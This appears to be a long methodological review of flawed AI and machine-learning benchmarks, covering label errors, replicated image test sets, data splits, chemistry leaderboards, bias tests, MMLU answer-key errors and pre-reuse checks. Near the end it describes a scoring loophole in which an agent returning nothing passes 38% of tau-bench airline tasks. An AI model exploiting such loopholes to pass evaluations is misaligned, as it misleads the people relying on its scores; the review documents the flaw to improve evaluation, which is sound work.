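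Even with working code, a low ratio on BBQ could mean either that the model is fair or that the test is insensitive, because BBQ changes the social group in a question and a fair model should give the same answer. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers did not change, but it scored 34%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options, so its consistency is weak evidence of fairness.

Li and colleagues accepted none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark as confirmed. They had not yet implemented two of their six required checks, so no combination could have passed, and the result doesn't show whether the benchmarks are sound. The study is also small, with two models and 200 items per benchmark. But it shows that an audit with broken measurements can still produce plausible numbers. The larger audits also depend on automated steps that could fail in this way.

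### Errors that the auditor shares

An auditor with no software bugs can still make the same mistakes as the people who labeled the data. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether a chatbot's answer is safe. One agent argues that the answer violates a written policy, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict. The team examined cases where the system disagreed with the human labels in existing datasets and reported several where the labels seemed wrong. In one, a chatbot recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, and the answer is labeled safe.

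Some of these corrections depend on which policy is applied. In another example, a chatbot cheerfully agrees to write a fake news article that spreads panic, but the quoted part of its answer contains no article. The dataset labels this safe, while CourtGuard classifies it as unsafe because the policy it was using prohibits encouraging crime. The original label could be reasonable under a scoring rule based on usable harmful content.

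The larger limitation is that the team looked for label errors only where CourtGuard disagreed with the label. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 1,000 labels are wrong, and an auditor correctly judges 810 of the 900 items with correct labels and 50 of the 100 with wrong ones. It disagrees with 140 labels, 90 correct and 50 wrong. People who review all 140 will find those 50 errors but miss the other 50, where the auditor made the same mistake as the label.

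Correcting only the disputed labels would also make the auditor look more accurate than it is. The auditor is right on 860 of the 1,000 items, or 86%. It also agrees with 86% of the original labels, because the 50 errors it shares with the labelers are scored as correct and the 50 labeler errors it caught are scored as mistakes. After the correction, it agrees with 910 labels and appears to be 91% accurate. Suleymanov and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring CourtGuard against the original labels. But their examples can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. That would require people to check a random sample that includes items on which CourtGuard and the labelers agree.

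## Do flawed conventions change which system looks best?

A benchmark with many faults can still rank systems correctly. FrontierMath, for example, ranked models in much the same order before and after Epoch AI corrected it. Many people use a benchmark only to choose between two models or to check whether a new method beats an old one, so they need only the ranking. For them, it may be best to leave an old convention alone, because a repair makes new scores incomparable with old ones and doesn't improve a ranking that was already right.

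The best evidence for this policy comes from image recognition. In 2012, a neural network beat other programs by a wide margin at classifying ImageNet's photographs. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits that result with starting the deep learning revolution. Researchers kept tuning their models against the same test images for years, which raised the fear that newer models ranked higher only because they had adapted to those images.

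### New test sets for old image benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection the originals came from, and two graduate students stood in for the original labelers. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals, paid crowd workers to pick those that matched each label, and kept 10,000.

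"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested dozens of published models on the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets and on newly collected versions. Accuracy on the new versions was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 lower for ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. When the right label could be anywhere in the model's top five guesses, its accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

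The order of the models hardly changed. The model that had ranked first on ImageNet came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. A straight line predicted the new scores well from the old ones:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a milder problem, in which tuning on the test images raised every model's score by about the same amount. That would also have left the models' ranking unchanged.

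### An error in the rebuilding

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder than the old ones. They had tried to prevent this by matching the new images to the old ones on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who say that an image matches its label. Images with a low selection frequency tend to be confusing, and models often get them wrong.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in this matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Each selection frequency was estimated from about ten workers' votes, so it was partly due to chance. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for clarity, while the new Flickr candidates were unfiltered and on average less clear. When a candidate and an ImageNet picture both got eight votes out of ten, the candidate's score was more likely to be too high by chance.

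They illustrate this with two piles of coins, one containing only two-headed coins and the other 1,024 fair ones. If someone flips every coin ten times, on average one fair coin will land heads all ten times. That coin's record matches the two-headed coins', but its next ten flips will probably include tails.

In a simple model of how the error depends on the number of workers, n, a share n/(n + k) of the matched set has the intended clarity and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. The constant k depends on how clarity varies among the images. With k = 4, as in one of the team's illustrations, 71% of the set is as intended with ten workers and 91% with 40.

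Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. Adjusting for the new ratings cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 ratings per image leave some random error, and a statistical correction for it reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

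About eight of the 11.7 points therefore came from the repair rather than from any weakness the models had on new images. This strengthens the case for leaving old conventions alone, because even a careful team introduced a large error when it rebuilt a test. But the same error also shows that scores can change a lot while the models' ranking stays almost the same.

### MNIST's lost digits

Researchers could check MNIST's old test set against other images from the same original sample. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits that its makers prepared in 1994 from a larger US government collection. They produced 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 and the exact preprocessing steps were lost.

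Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the steps used to create MNIST. The published description was precise about which digits to select, yet following it gave one zero too many and one eight too few. It was vague about how to crop, shrink and center the images. Yadav and Bottou drafted the steps, matched some of the resulting digits to known MNIST digits, such as the lightest zero, and adjusted the steps until the fine patterns of gray agreed. In the end, 99.75% of the training images lined up with the originals, and the rest were off by one pixel.

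LeNet-5, an older neural network trained on the original training images, misread 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the reconstructions of the same digits, so the reconstruction was close enough to use in place of the original. It misread 1.08% of the 50,000 recovered digits, which means the official test had understated the error rate by about a quarter. But the settings that worked best on the official digits generally worked best, or nearly so, on the recovered ones.

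Yadav and Bottou explain this by the fact that researchers compare classifiers on the same digits. In an example based on theirs, classifier A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and classifier B misreads 170. They share 160 of these errors, so A alone misreads 40 digits and B alone misreads 10. The shared errors reveal nothing about which is better. A is worse, with 95% confidence, if

40 − 10 ≥ 1.7 × √(40 + 10)

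The left side is 30 and the right side is about 12, so the conclusion is safe. The separate error rates are much less certain, and their 95% intervals overlap (1.7% to 2.3% for A and 1.4% to 2.0% for B). Reusing a test adds to this uncertainty because some results will look good by luck. After 50 experiments on the same digits, the interval for A's error rate widens to half a percentage point either way, but the comparison between A and B would hold even if it were one of 4,545 comparisons.

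The reconstruction also revealed that an inherited rounding error placed MNIST's digits half a pixel off center on average. A classifier trained on correctly centered digits does substantially worse on the official test, because the test images still contain the error. It is therefore better to leave the error alone unless researchers fix it everywhere.

### Standard splits and random splits

Research on language is less reassuring. Many language datasets have a standard split that reflects the order in which the texts were published or collected. In 2019, Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick compared part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and found that rankings on the standard split could differ from rankings on random splits of the same data. A system that leads only on the standard split may do so because of which sentences happened to be in the test set.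 Gorman and Bedrick argued that researchers should split the data at random and use a significance test to check whether one system really beats another.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, agreed that a single standard split is a poor basis for comparison but rejected random splits as the remedy. Users care how a system does on text they will give it later, and a random split only reshuffles the text that researchers already have. The team tested this on seven language tasks, using standard splits where these existed, random splits, and two deliberately biased kinds. One put the longest sentences in the test set, and the other made the test set as different as possible from the training data. They then compared the results with those on new samples from similar sources, such as news from another agency or headlines from a later year.

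The table gives results for five of the tasks. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a random baseline.

| Task | Standard split | Random splits | Longest sentences | Most different | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Word classification | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
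| News classification | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Emoji prediction | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new data for all seven tasks. The biased splits usually gave closer estimates, but these were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so biased splits can't replace new data.

Most of these results concern the level of the scores, but Søgaard and colleagues also report one change in ranking. They compared their full tagger with a simpler version, which lacked the component that chooses the labels for a whole sentence jointly. The full tagger led by 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits. On the new sample, the simpler one led by 0.930 to 0.927, a small but statistically significant difference. A single pair of taggers doesn't show how common such reversals are, but using more random splits would not have revealed this one.

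The two positions concern different questions. Random splits can show whether a system's lead depends on how a dataset was divided, but not whether the lead will persist on data from another source. The rankings of prompt-injection detectors did not hold across sources.

### Drug-discovery leaderboards

Some of the most direct tests of whether flaws change which model ranks best come from chemistry, where models predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026) audited 51 datasets in *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*. In most of them, some molecules appeared in both the training and test data. Several also gave conflicting labels to the same molecule. But usually at most 5% of molecules were shared, and under 1% had severely conflicting labels.

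To see whether the flaws affected rankings, they rescored every model's existing predictions on 28 of the datasets, changing only which test molecules counted. About 59% of the test molecules had no flagged similarity or fault. Another 39% had the same core structure as a training molecule or closely resembled one, which can be legitimate but makes the test easier. Exact copies made up 1.3%, and molecules with duplicate or conflicting labels 0.9%.

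When the team scored only the unflagged molecules, the original leader stayed first in 23 of the 28 datasets and lost first place in the other five. In most cases, then, the leader's position did not depend on copied molecules or bad labels.

Rankings were less stable on test sets with more exact or near copies of training molecules. In 20 datasets, the original leader became more likely than not to lose first place when these copies made up 75% of the test set. But rankings were also unstable on random test sets of the same size, so part of the effect came from having few test molecules.

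Conflicting labels had a clearer effect. The team could build test sets rich in them for 14 datasets, and in 12 of these the top model was more likely than not to lose first place. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order as in the original ranking minus the share in reversed order, averaged 0.33. Without ties, this means that about a third of the pairs had switched. The test sets were deliberately unusual, so the result shows that conflicting labels can change rankings but doesn't estimate how many published rankings are wrong.

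Schuh and colleagues changed the test for all models at once. Rankings are more vulnerable when a fault affects only some of the competitors. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined the top three entries on each of 22 public leaderboards for drug properties, ten different models in all, and found direct or indirect leakage of test data in three. They also deliberately tuned versions of their own model on the public test data, which substantially raised its rank. Many of the team work for a company with a competing model, so they had an interest in finding fault with the leaders, but their result still shows how easily a single entrant can climb by tuning on test data.

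Individual papers can introduce such differences through their own code. *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, an audit of how researchers used a benchmark for identifying molecules, found evaluation problems in at least 17 of the 26 papers that reported results in the benchmark's first year. The problems included data leakage, software bugs and differing versions of the metrics.

A ranking compiled from several papers has the same weakness if the benchmark changed between them. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that this happened to Tox21, a set of toxicity tests. MoleculeNet, a popular collection of chemistry benchmarks, included Tox21 with a different split and different preprocessing, so later scores are not comparable with the original ones. The comparison of classifiers on the same MNIST digits does not apply here, because the Tox21 systems were evaluated on different versions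 of the benchmark.

### When a flaw preserves the order

An invented example shows how harmless flaws differ from harmful ones. System A solves 700 of 1,000 math problems and system B solves 650, but the scoring script wrongly rejects any answer written as a decimal.

| | System A | System B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 650 | A |
| Score if each writes 100 correct answers as decimals | 600 | 550 | A |
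| Score if A writes 100 as decimals and B writes 20 | 600 | 630 | B |

The flaw is identical in the last two rows. It preserves the order when it costs both systems the same and reverses the order when it mostly hits A. In general, let T be a system's true score and e the error that the flaw adds, which is negative if the flaw lowers the score. If A is truly better, it stays ahead as long as

e_B − e_A < T_A − T_B

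In the last row, the errors are −100 for A and −20 for B. They differ by 80, more than A's true lead of 50, so the ranking flips. A big lead can hold even when the errors are quite unequal, but a small difference between errors can reverse the one- or two-point leads common at the top of leaderboards.

The errors don't have to be equal if weaker systems lose more. On CIFAR-10, some models lost 3 points and others 15, but the order held because the largest losses fell on the models that were already behind. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose each model has a single skill level s and each image a difficulty d. The model is right if s exceeds d plus some random noise, which follows a standard normal distribution. If difficulty is also normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ², then difficulty plus noise has mean μ and variance σ² + 1, and

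accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 76% and 64%. If harder images raise μ to 0.5, they score 64% and 50%. No change in μ or σ can put the less skilled model ahead.

This result depends on the assumption that one skill determines every score. That assumption is plausible for the image classifiers, because most were neural networks of similar design and they shared many errors on CIFAR-10. It fails when a flaw raises or lowers scores because of something other than the skill under test, such as prior exposure to the answers or formatting habits. Language models differ a lot in how they format answers, as the effect of RedSage-Bench's line-break rule on Qwen3.6 showed.

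### When the order is right and the decision is wrong

Even a perfect ranking is not enough to make a decision that depends on an absolute level. For example, a company might release a chatbot only if a set of attacks succeeds less than 5% of the time, but use a judge that misses half of the successful attacks on every model.

| Model | True attack success rate | Reported rate | Should it pass? | Does it pass? |
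|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12% | 6% | No | No |
| D | 8% | 4% | No | Yes |
| E | 4% | 2% | Yes | Yes |

The judge ranks the three models correctly, but the company still releases D, which exceeds the limit. The same problem arises when a developer adds safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. If the test marks correct answers wrong equally often for every model, the most capable model still comes first, but its score may stay below the level that triggers the safeguards.

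The image benchmarks ranked models well but would have failed as a basis for such decisions. Under a rule requiring 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the best models would have passed on the old images, but none would have passed on the new ones. Under a 1% limit on misread digits, LeNet-5 would have passed on MNIST's official test, at 0.82%, and failed on the recovered digits, at 1.08%. The 95% interval around 0.82% already reached slightly above 1%, which gave a cautious reader some warning. However, the usual interval doesn't account for errors in how the images were chosen.

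It may be unclear which level is right. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr pictures and checked all three for wrong labels. The versions differed only in how strongly crowd workers had to agree that a picture matched its label.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average accuracy compared with the old test |
|---|---|---|
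| To match the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten clearest per category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule for selecting images moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the whole range among the neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet (the 2012 winner) and some models built to match it. None of the three versions is wrong, so "80% accurate" has no fixed meaning unless the selection rule is specified.

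One defense of old conventions is that a company can set its threshold on the same flawed test. If a model that has proved acceptable in use scores 4% with the judge that misses half of all successful attacks, the company can require new models to score no more than 4%, and the judge's error cancels out. This approach is sound if evidence from outside the test shows that the older model is acceptable and the judge misses the same share of successful attacks on both models. However, judges' error rates often differ between models. If the judge misses three-quarters of the successful attacks on the new model, a reported rate of 4% means a true rate of 16%, twice the older model's 8%.

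## Why do flawed conventions stay in use after they are known?

Keeping an old test lets a company compare a new model with one it already trusts. Researchers also keep old tests for comparison, because a new jailbreak defense matters only if it beats earlier ones, and the published results for those come from existing benchmarks. Beyer and colleagues note that even companies with large internal test sets report results on the small public ones to make comparison with academic work easier.

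Suppose a team wants to compare a new method with eight older ones on a benchmark it knows is flawed. If it uses the benchmark as it is, it can run only its own method and copy the other eight scores from earlier papers. If it repairs the benchmark first, it has to run all nine methods, and readers can't compare the results with anything else in the literature. The team may therefore keep the flawed version, because the first to switch faces these drawbacks even though the field would gain if everyone switched.

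Reuse also saves the work of writing new items. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 from 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. They see the increase as a sign that the field is maturing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and report that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. The exact share is uncertain because their recommendations give a lower figure, 38.2%, for a broader category that also includes reuse of human exams.

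### Which safety tests developers choose

Röttger and colleagues also examined what developers reported when they released models. They took the top 50 entries as of July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. These entries came from 29 releases, and developers reported results on at least one open safety dataset for 13 of those releases.

The releases used only 14 such datasets in total. TruthfulQA appeared in eight, BBQ in six, and RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen and Anthropic's red-teaming data in three each. All five date from 2022 or earlier, although 102 of the 144 datasets in the review came out in 2023 or later. Some delay is normal because new datasets take time to become known, but Röttger and colleagues argue that RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, in which the model's task is to continue a piece of text, do not reflect how people use chatbots.

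Shared software may help keep old tests popular, since a test that comes with a harness is easier to run. TruthfulQA was in four of nine well-known benchmark collections, more than any other safety dataset. But the developers of these collections also have reason to add tests that are already popular, so the counts can't show how much the software contributed.

Inclusion in an evaluation harness does not show that a benchmark is good. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on 46 criteria, such as whether the evaluation code is available. MMLU came last, with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's harness, included both. *BetterBench* also found that model developers reported scores on both without mentioning the difference in quality. It suggests that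 developers expect reviewers to want a wide range of results, but it did not test this explanation.

### Why few people maintain old benchmarks

Benchmarks need repair after their release, but academic careers offer little reward for doing it. Beyer and colleagues say that academic institutions don't give enough credit for maintaining shared evaluation software to justify the effort. Researchers therefore have less reason to build their methods into software that may soon stop working.

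Reuel and colleagues scored maintenance by whether someone had checked the code within the past year, whether users had a working way to report problems, and whether the benchmark listed a contact person. The average was 9.7 out of 15, just below the 10 they consider reasonably good. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) cataloged 195 safety benchmarks and classed 137 code repositories (70%) and 96 Hugging Face datasets (49%) as stale.

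The counts suggest that if a user reports a wrong label today, it will often go uncorrected. They don't show how many of these benchmarks contain known errors, and a benchmark without recent updates is not necessarily flawed, because a fixed set of questions may need no changes for years.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much work neglected code creates for its users. They studied 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (models making things up), all released between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, with up to four hours for setup and debugging, and the team kept the better result. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

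| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| Had no public code to run | 7 |

Of the 31 benchmarks, 12 ran without changes (39% of the total, or half of the 24 with code). The most common problems were mismatched software versions and file paths that existed only on the original developers' computers.

Repairing a benchmark's code can introduce new hidden assumptions. Six repositories broke, or risked breaking, when OpenAI changed the software library that programs use to contact its models. One tester rewrote the benchmarks' requests to suit the new library, while the other added code to translate them or altered the library. Both repairs worked, but a paper that used either one might name only the benchmark and not mention the repair. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs produced different scores.

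One explanation for the poor state of the code is that peer reviewers and citation counts reward new research but not the code behind it. The people who spend hours debugging are often early-career researchers with little power to change these incentives.

### What citation counts can show

Chu and colleagues then looked for features associated with wider adoption, which they measured mainly by citations per day. The strongest was the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author, measured by h-index, which had a rank correlation of 0.71 with citations per day. A researcher with 30 papers that each have at least 30 citations has an h-index of 30.

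One study found that benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than benchmarks with no accessible code (p = 0.004). It found no significant difference in citations between benchmarks whose code ran as released and those whose code needed changes, so the result doesn't show that researchers avoid broken code. Citations also weren't significantly correlated with standards such as the Pylint score, an automatic rating of errors and style in Python code.

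A correlation across these 31 benchmarks doesn't establish causation. Prominent researchers may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may build better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

The absence of a correlation with code standards is also weak evidence. With only 27 public repositories, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant, and testing many features at once raises that threshold. A moderate preference for better code could therefore have gone undetected.

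Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. A researcher may cite a paper to criticize its benchmark or to refer to something else in it. Solanke notes that AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations, but its paper also introduced the GCG attack, so many of those citations may have nothing to do with AdvBench's requests.

A wrong answer key or a misleading split wouldn't lower the code's Pylint score, so the study can't show whether researchers knowingly choose flawed tests. It supports only the narrower conclusion that a benchmark could become widely cited without well-written code.

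The benchmarks were not unusually bad compared with the 382 other safety papers in the study. Chu and colleagues found accessible repositories for 87% of the benchmark papers, though some held only data, and for 44% of the others. The benchmark code also had slightly better Pylint scores.

### The case for continuing to use a flawed benchmark

Beyer and colleagues want better safety evaluations, but they also set out the opposing view that flawed tests are probably not a fundamental barrier to progress. They point to evidence that improvements in model design developed on one dataset often carry over to different data. Image generators also improved rapidly while researchers relied on the usual measures of image quality, which critics have shown are biased and disagree with human judgment.

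This is a good argument against waiting for perfect benchmarks, but it doesn't show how fast the field would have moved with better ones. The comparison with image generation also only partly fits. Anyone can see when a generated picture has improved, but a chatbot's rare harmful answers are much harder to notice without a test, so a bad safety test can mislead people for longer.

Beyer and colleagues also give a contrary example, the decade-long effort to protect image classifiers against attacks that alter a picture slightly to make the model misclassify it. The problem remains largely unsolved, and they partly blame faulty evaluations, which made it hard to tell which defenses worked.

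Known errors may also leave a ranking intact, as they did with FrontierMath. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 medical questions. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking of the twelve models only by separating two that had tied.

Part of this stability was automatic, because at least 59 of the 125 questions had been missed by all twelve models, and removing a question that every model missed can't change their order. The result still supports using the original questions to rank models, though not to give them an absolute score.

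The argument for reusing a flawed convention is strongest when a researcher knows the flaw and can explain why it doesn't affect the conclusion. This is easier with old benchmarks because critics have had years to document their faults, though that doesn't help if later users ignore the criticism.

### Bias tests that outlived their critics

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both from 2020, test whether language models prefer stereotypes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) gives an example from StereoSet, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (unrelated). CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences, and in each pair one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. Its score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so a score near 50% suggests no overall preference.

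*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) described its dataset as substantially more reliable than StereoSet, partly because crowd workers had approved 80% of a sample of its examples, compared with 62% for StereoSet. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) found that benchmarks of this type often lacked a clear account of what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about stereotyping.

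*BanStereoSet* (2024) adapted StereoSet for Bangla, and its annotators corrected sentences by hand for five of the problems that Blodgett's team had described.

| Problem | Sentences affected |
|---|---|
| Unrelated groups or attributes | 58 |
| Harmless or irrelevant stereotype | 47 |
| Awkward, unnatural sentence | 35 |
| Options that don't express a stereotype and its opposite | 15 |
| Stereotype about a broad group applied to a narrower one | 9 |

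Each problem can lead a model to choose one option for reasons unrelated to prejudice. For example, if one sentence is awkward and the other natural, a model may choose the natural one regardless of what it implies about a group.

Researchers still use CrowS-Pairs. Its creators accepted the criticism, and its repository now carries a warning that the dataset "may not be a good indicator of the presence of social biases". *MASCRDM* (September 2026) uses it to score models for bias. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (November 2026) uses translated versions to find the parts of a model that contribute to bias. If a pair doesn't express a real stereotype, this method could wrongly identify a part that responds to something else as a source of bias.

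*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses both datasets and justifies this by saying that it matches their original purpose. It does, but the criticism was that the datasets serve that purpose badly. *On The Role of Reasoning in the Identification of Subtle Stereotypes* (2023) uses StereoSet despite knowing its faults. It cites Blodgett and colleagues and acknowledges that the dataset has mislabeled examples, which probably limit the accuracy a model can reach. These papers show that the datasets are still used, but not how common this is.

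Fixing the sentences would not be enough, because the scoring rule is also flawed. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly Llama-3.1-8B associates boys and girls with being good at math. The table gives the average log-probability of each phrase after each group. Values closer to zero mean the phrase is more likely.

| Phrase | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Boys minus girls |
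|---|---|---|---|
| Good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| Bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

Neither row alone shows how the model associates gender with mathematical ability. The first row suggests that it associates girls with being better at math, but the model also assigns a higher probability to "bad at math" after "Girls". Stepanova and colleagues subtract the second difference from the first, which gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. This result points toward the usual stereotype about boys, the opposite of what the first row suggests.

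Stepanova and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in 17% to 30% of the stereotypes they tested, across several models and four languages. The stereotypes came from another dataset, so these figures are not an error rate for CrowS-Pairs, but CrowS-Pairs also compares groups without checking the opposite attribute. Tests from the 2010s had compared two groups and two attributes, and Stepanova and colleagues are surprised that many later tests dropped the comparison of attributes.

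### Wrong answers in MMLU

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which would be about 900 of the 14,042 in the test set. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions, including wrong reference answers in about a third. The project also released a corrected version, MMLU-Redux, made up of the questions it had re-checked.

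Like the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, these errors can favor a model that has memorized the test, because it can reproduce the wrong answers in the key.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder reported more errors in MMLU's answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of the 63, and the other 29 were new.

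MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 answer keys among these 5,406 questions, so the total with the new ones is at least 114, or 2.1%. That is lower than the earlier estimate, which also counts unclear questions and questions with several correct answers. It can still affect a close comparison, because a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 98%.

Researchers now use both the original MMLU and corrected versions of it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests general knowledge with an expanded corrected edition, MMLU-Redux 2.0, and *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) reports results on both the original and corrected sets. Using the original is not always careless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the full original test set, mainly to find questions that 49 models all answered correctly.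 Errors in the answer key should do little harm there, because 49 models are unlikely to all match a wrong answer unless many of them have memorized it.

### Do remedies change later use?

None of these studies measured how often researchers used a benchmark before and after a remedy. The available evidence consists of individual cases.

| Remedy | Case | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the repository | CrowS-Pairs | Researchers still used it in 2026 |
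| Corrected version | MMLU | Some researchers switched, and others kept the original |
| Corrected version | ProPublica's COMPAS file | Some recent studies probably still used the faulty labels |
| Replacement by the original makers | TruthfulQA | At least one harness guide still gives the old format as the default |
| Withdrawal of support | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it |

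A warning takes little effort to add, but it works only if people see it. Someone who loads CrowS-Pairs through a harness may never see the warning in its repository. If the harness displayed the warning before each run, more users would see it, though they could still ignore it, just as some researchers ignored StereoSet's faults despite knowing about them.

Researchers can switch to a corrected version of a benchmark, as some did with MMLU-Redux, the clearest example here. But the original remains available under the better-known name. Changing a harness's default would reach people who never deliberately choose a version, but it needs a new version number because new scores could otherwise differ from old ones without explanation. Reuel and colleagues recommend marking even small changes, such as the removal of a faulty prompt, and releasing a new version of the benchmark for large ones.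 Version numbers let readers see which scores are comparable, though they don't give anyone a reason to switch.

Reuel and colleagues recommend that makers who retire a benchmark announce their plans, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark as retired. The archive lets others check old results, and the label discourages new ones. They did not score any of the 24 benchmarks on retirement, because all were still active. A company or leaderboard can stop reporting a benchmark immediately, as OpenAI did, but others can still use it.

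Disclosure is the most practical remedy when a researcher has a good reason to reuse old data. Bean and colleagues recommend that a new benchmark identify any reused data, report their known limitations, explain any changes, and compare results on the old and new versions. The comparison takes the most effort, but it preserves the link to earlier work, which is the main reason people keep flawed tests. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) shows how much checking data before reuse can reveal. Its reviewers relabeled 134 sentences from StereoSet and judged that 31 were at least somewhat stereotyping, 25 were harmful in some other way, and 78 were not stereotyping at all.

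## Which checks would catch a flawed convention before it is reused?

Warnings and corrected versions reach only some of a benchmark's later users, but a team can check a benchmark for faults before adopting it. The table lists seven checks, from fewest to most working hours. The hours are rough estimates for a benchmark of a few hundred items, and they assume that the team has already collected a model's outputs.

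| Check | Rough cost | Documented failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed in answers whose mark is known | 1 hour | A harness gave MATH's own reference solutions about 70% |
| Score the stored outputs with a second rule | 2 hours | A refusal phrase list counted most garbled answers as successful attacks |
| Search for near-duplicates | 2 hours | AdvBench contains 24 requests for bomb-making instructions |
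| Run a partial-input baseline | 3 hours | Clues in TruthfulQA's options usually identified the right answer without the question |
| Have people label a random sample | 6 hours | More than half of the sampled virology questions in MMLU had errors |
| Trace provenance | 8 hours | A file named "train" contains 4,500 of MATH's test problems |
| Split again by source, author or date | Minutes to days | Prompt-attack detectors did much worse on datasets left out of training |

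### Answers whose mark is known

The team runs outputs whose correct score is obvious through the scoring script. A reference solution should pass, and a blank answer should normally fail. For a refusal benchmark, useful test answers include a refusal worded unusually, a helpful answer that contains "never", and a reply that refuses in its first sentence and then helps.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested τ-bench's airline tasks with an agent that returns nothing. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks involve impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring script counts an unchanged database as success.

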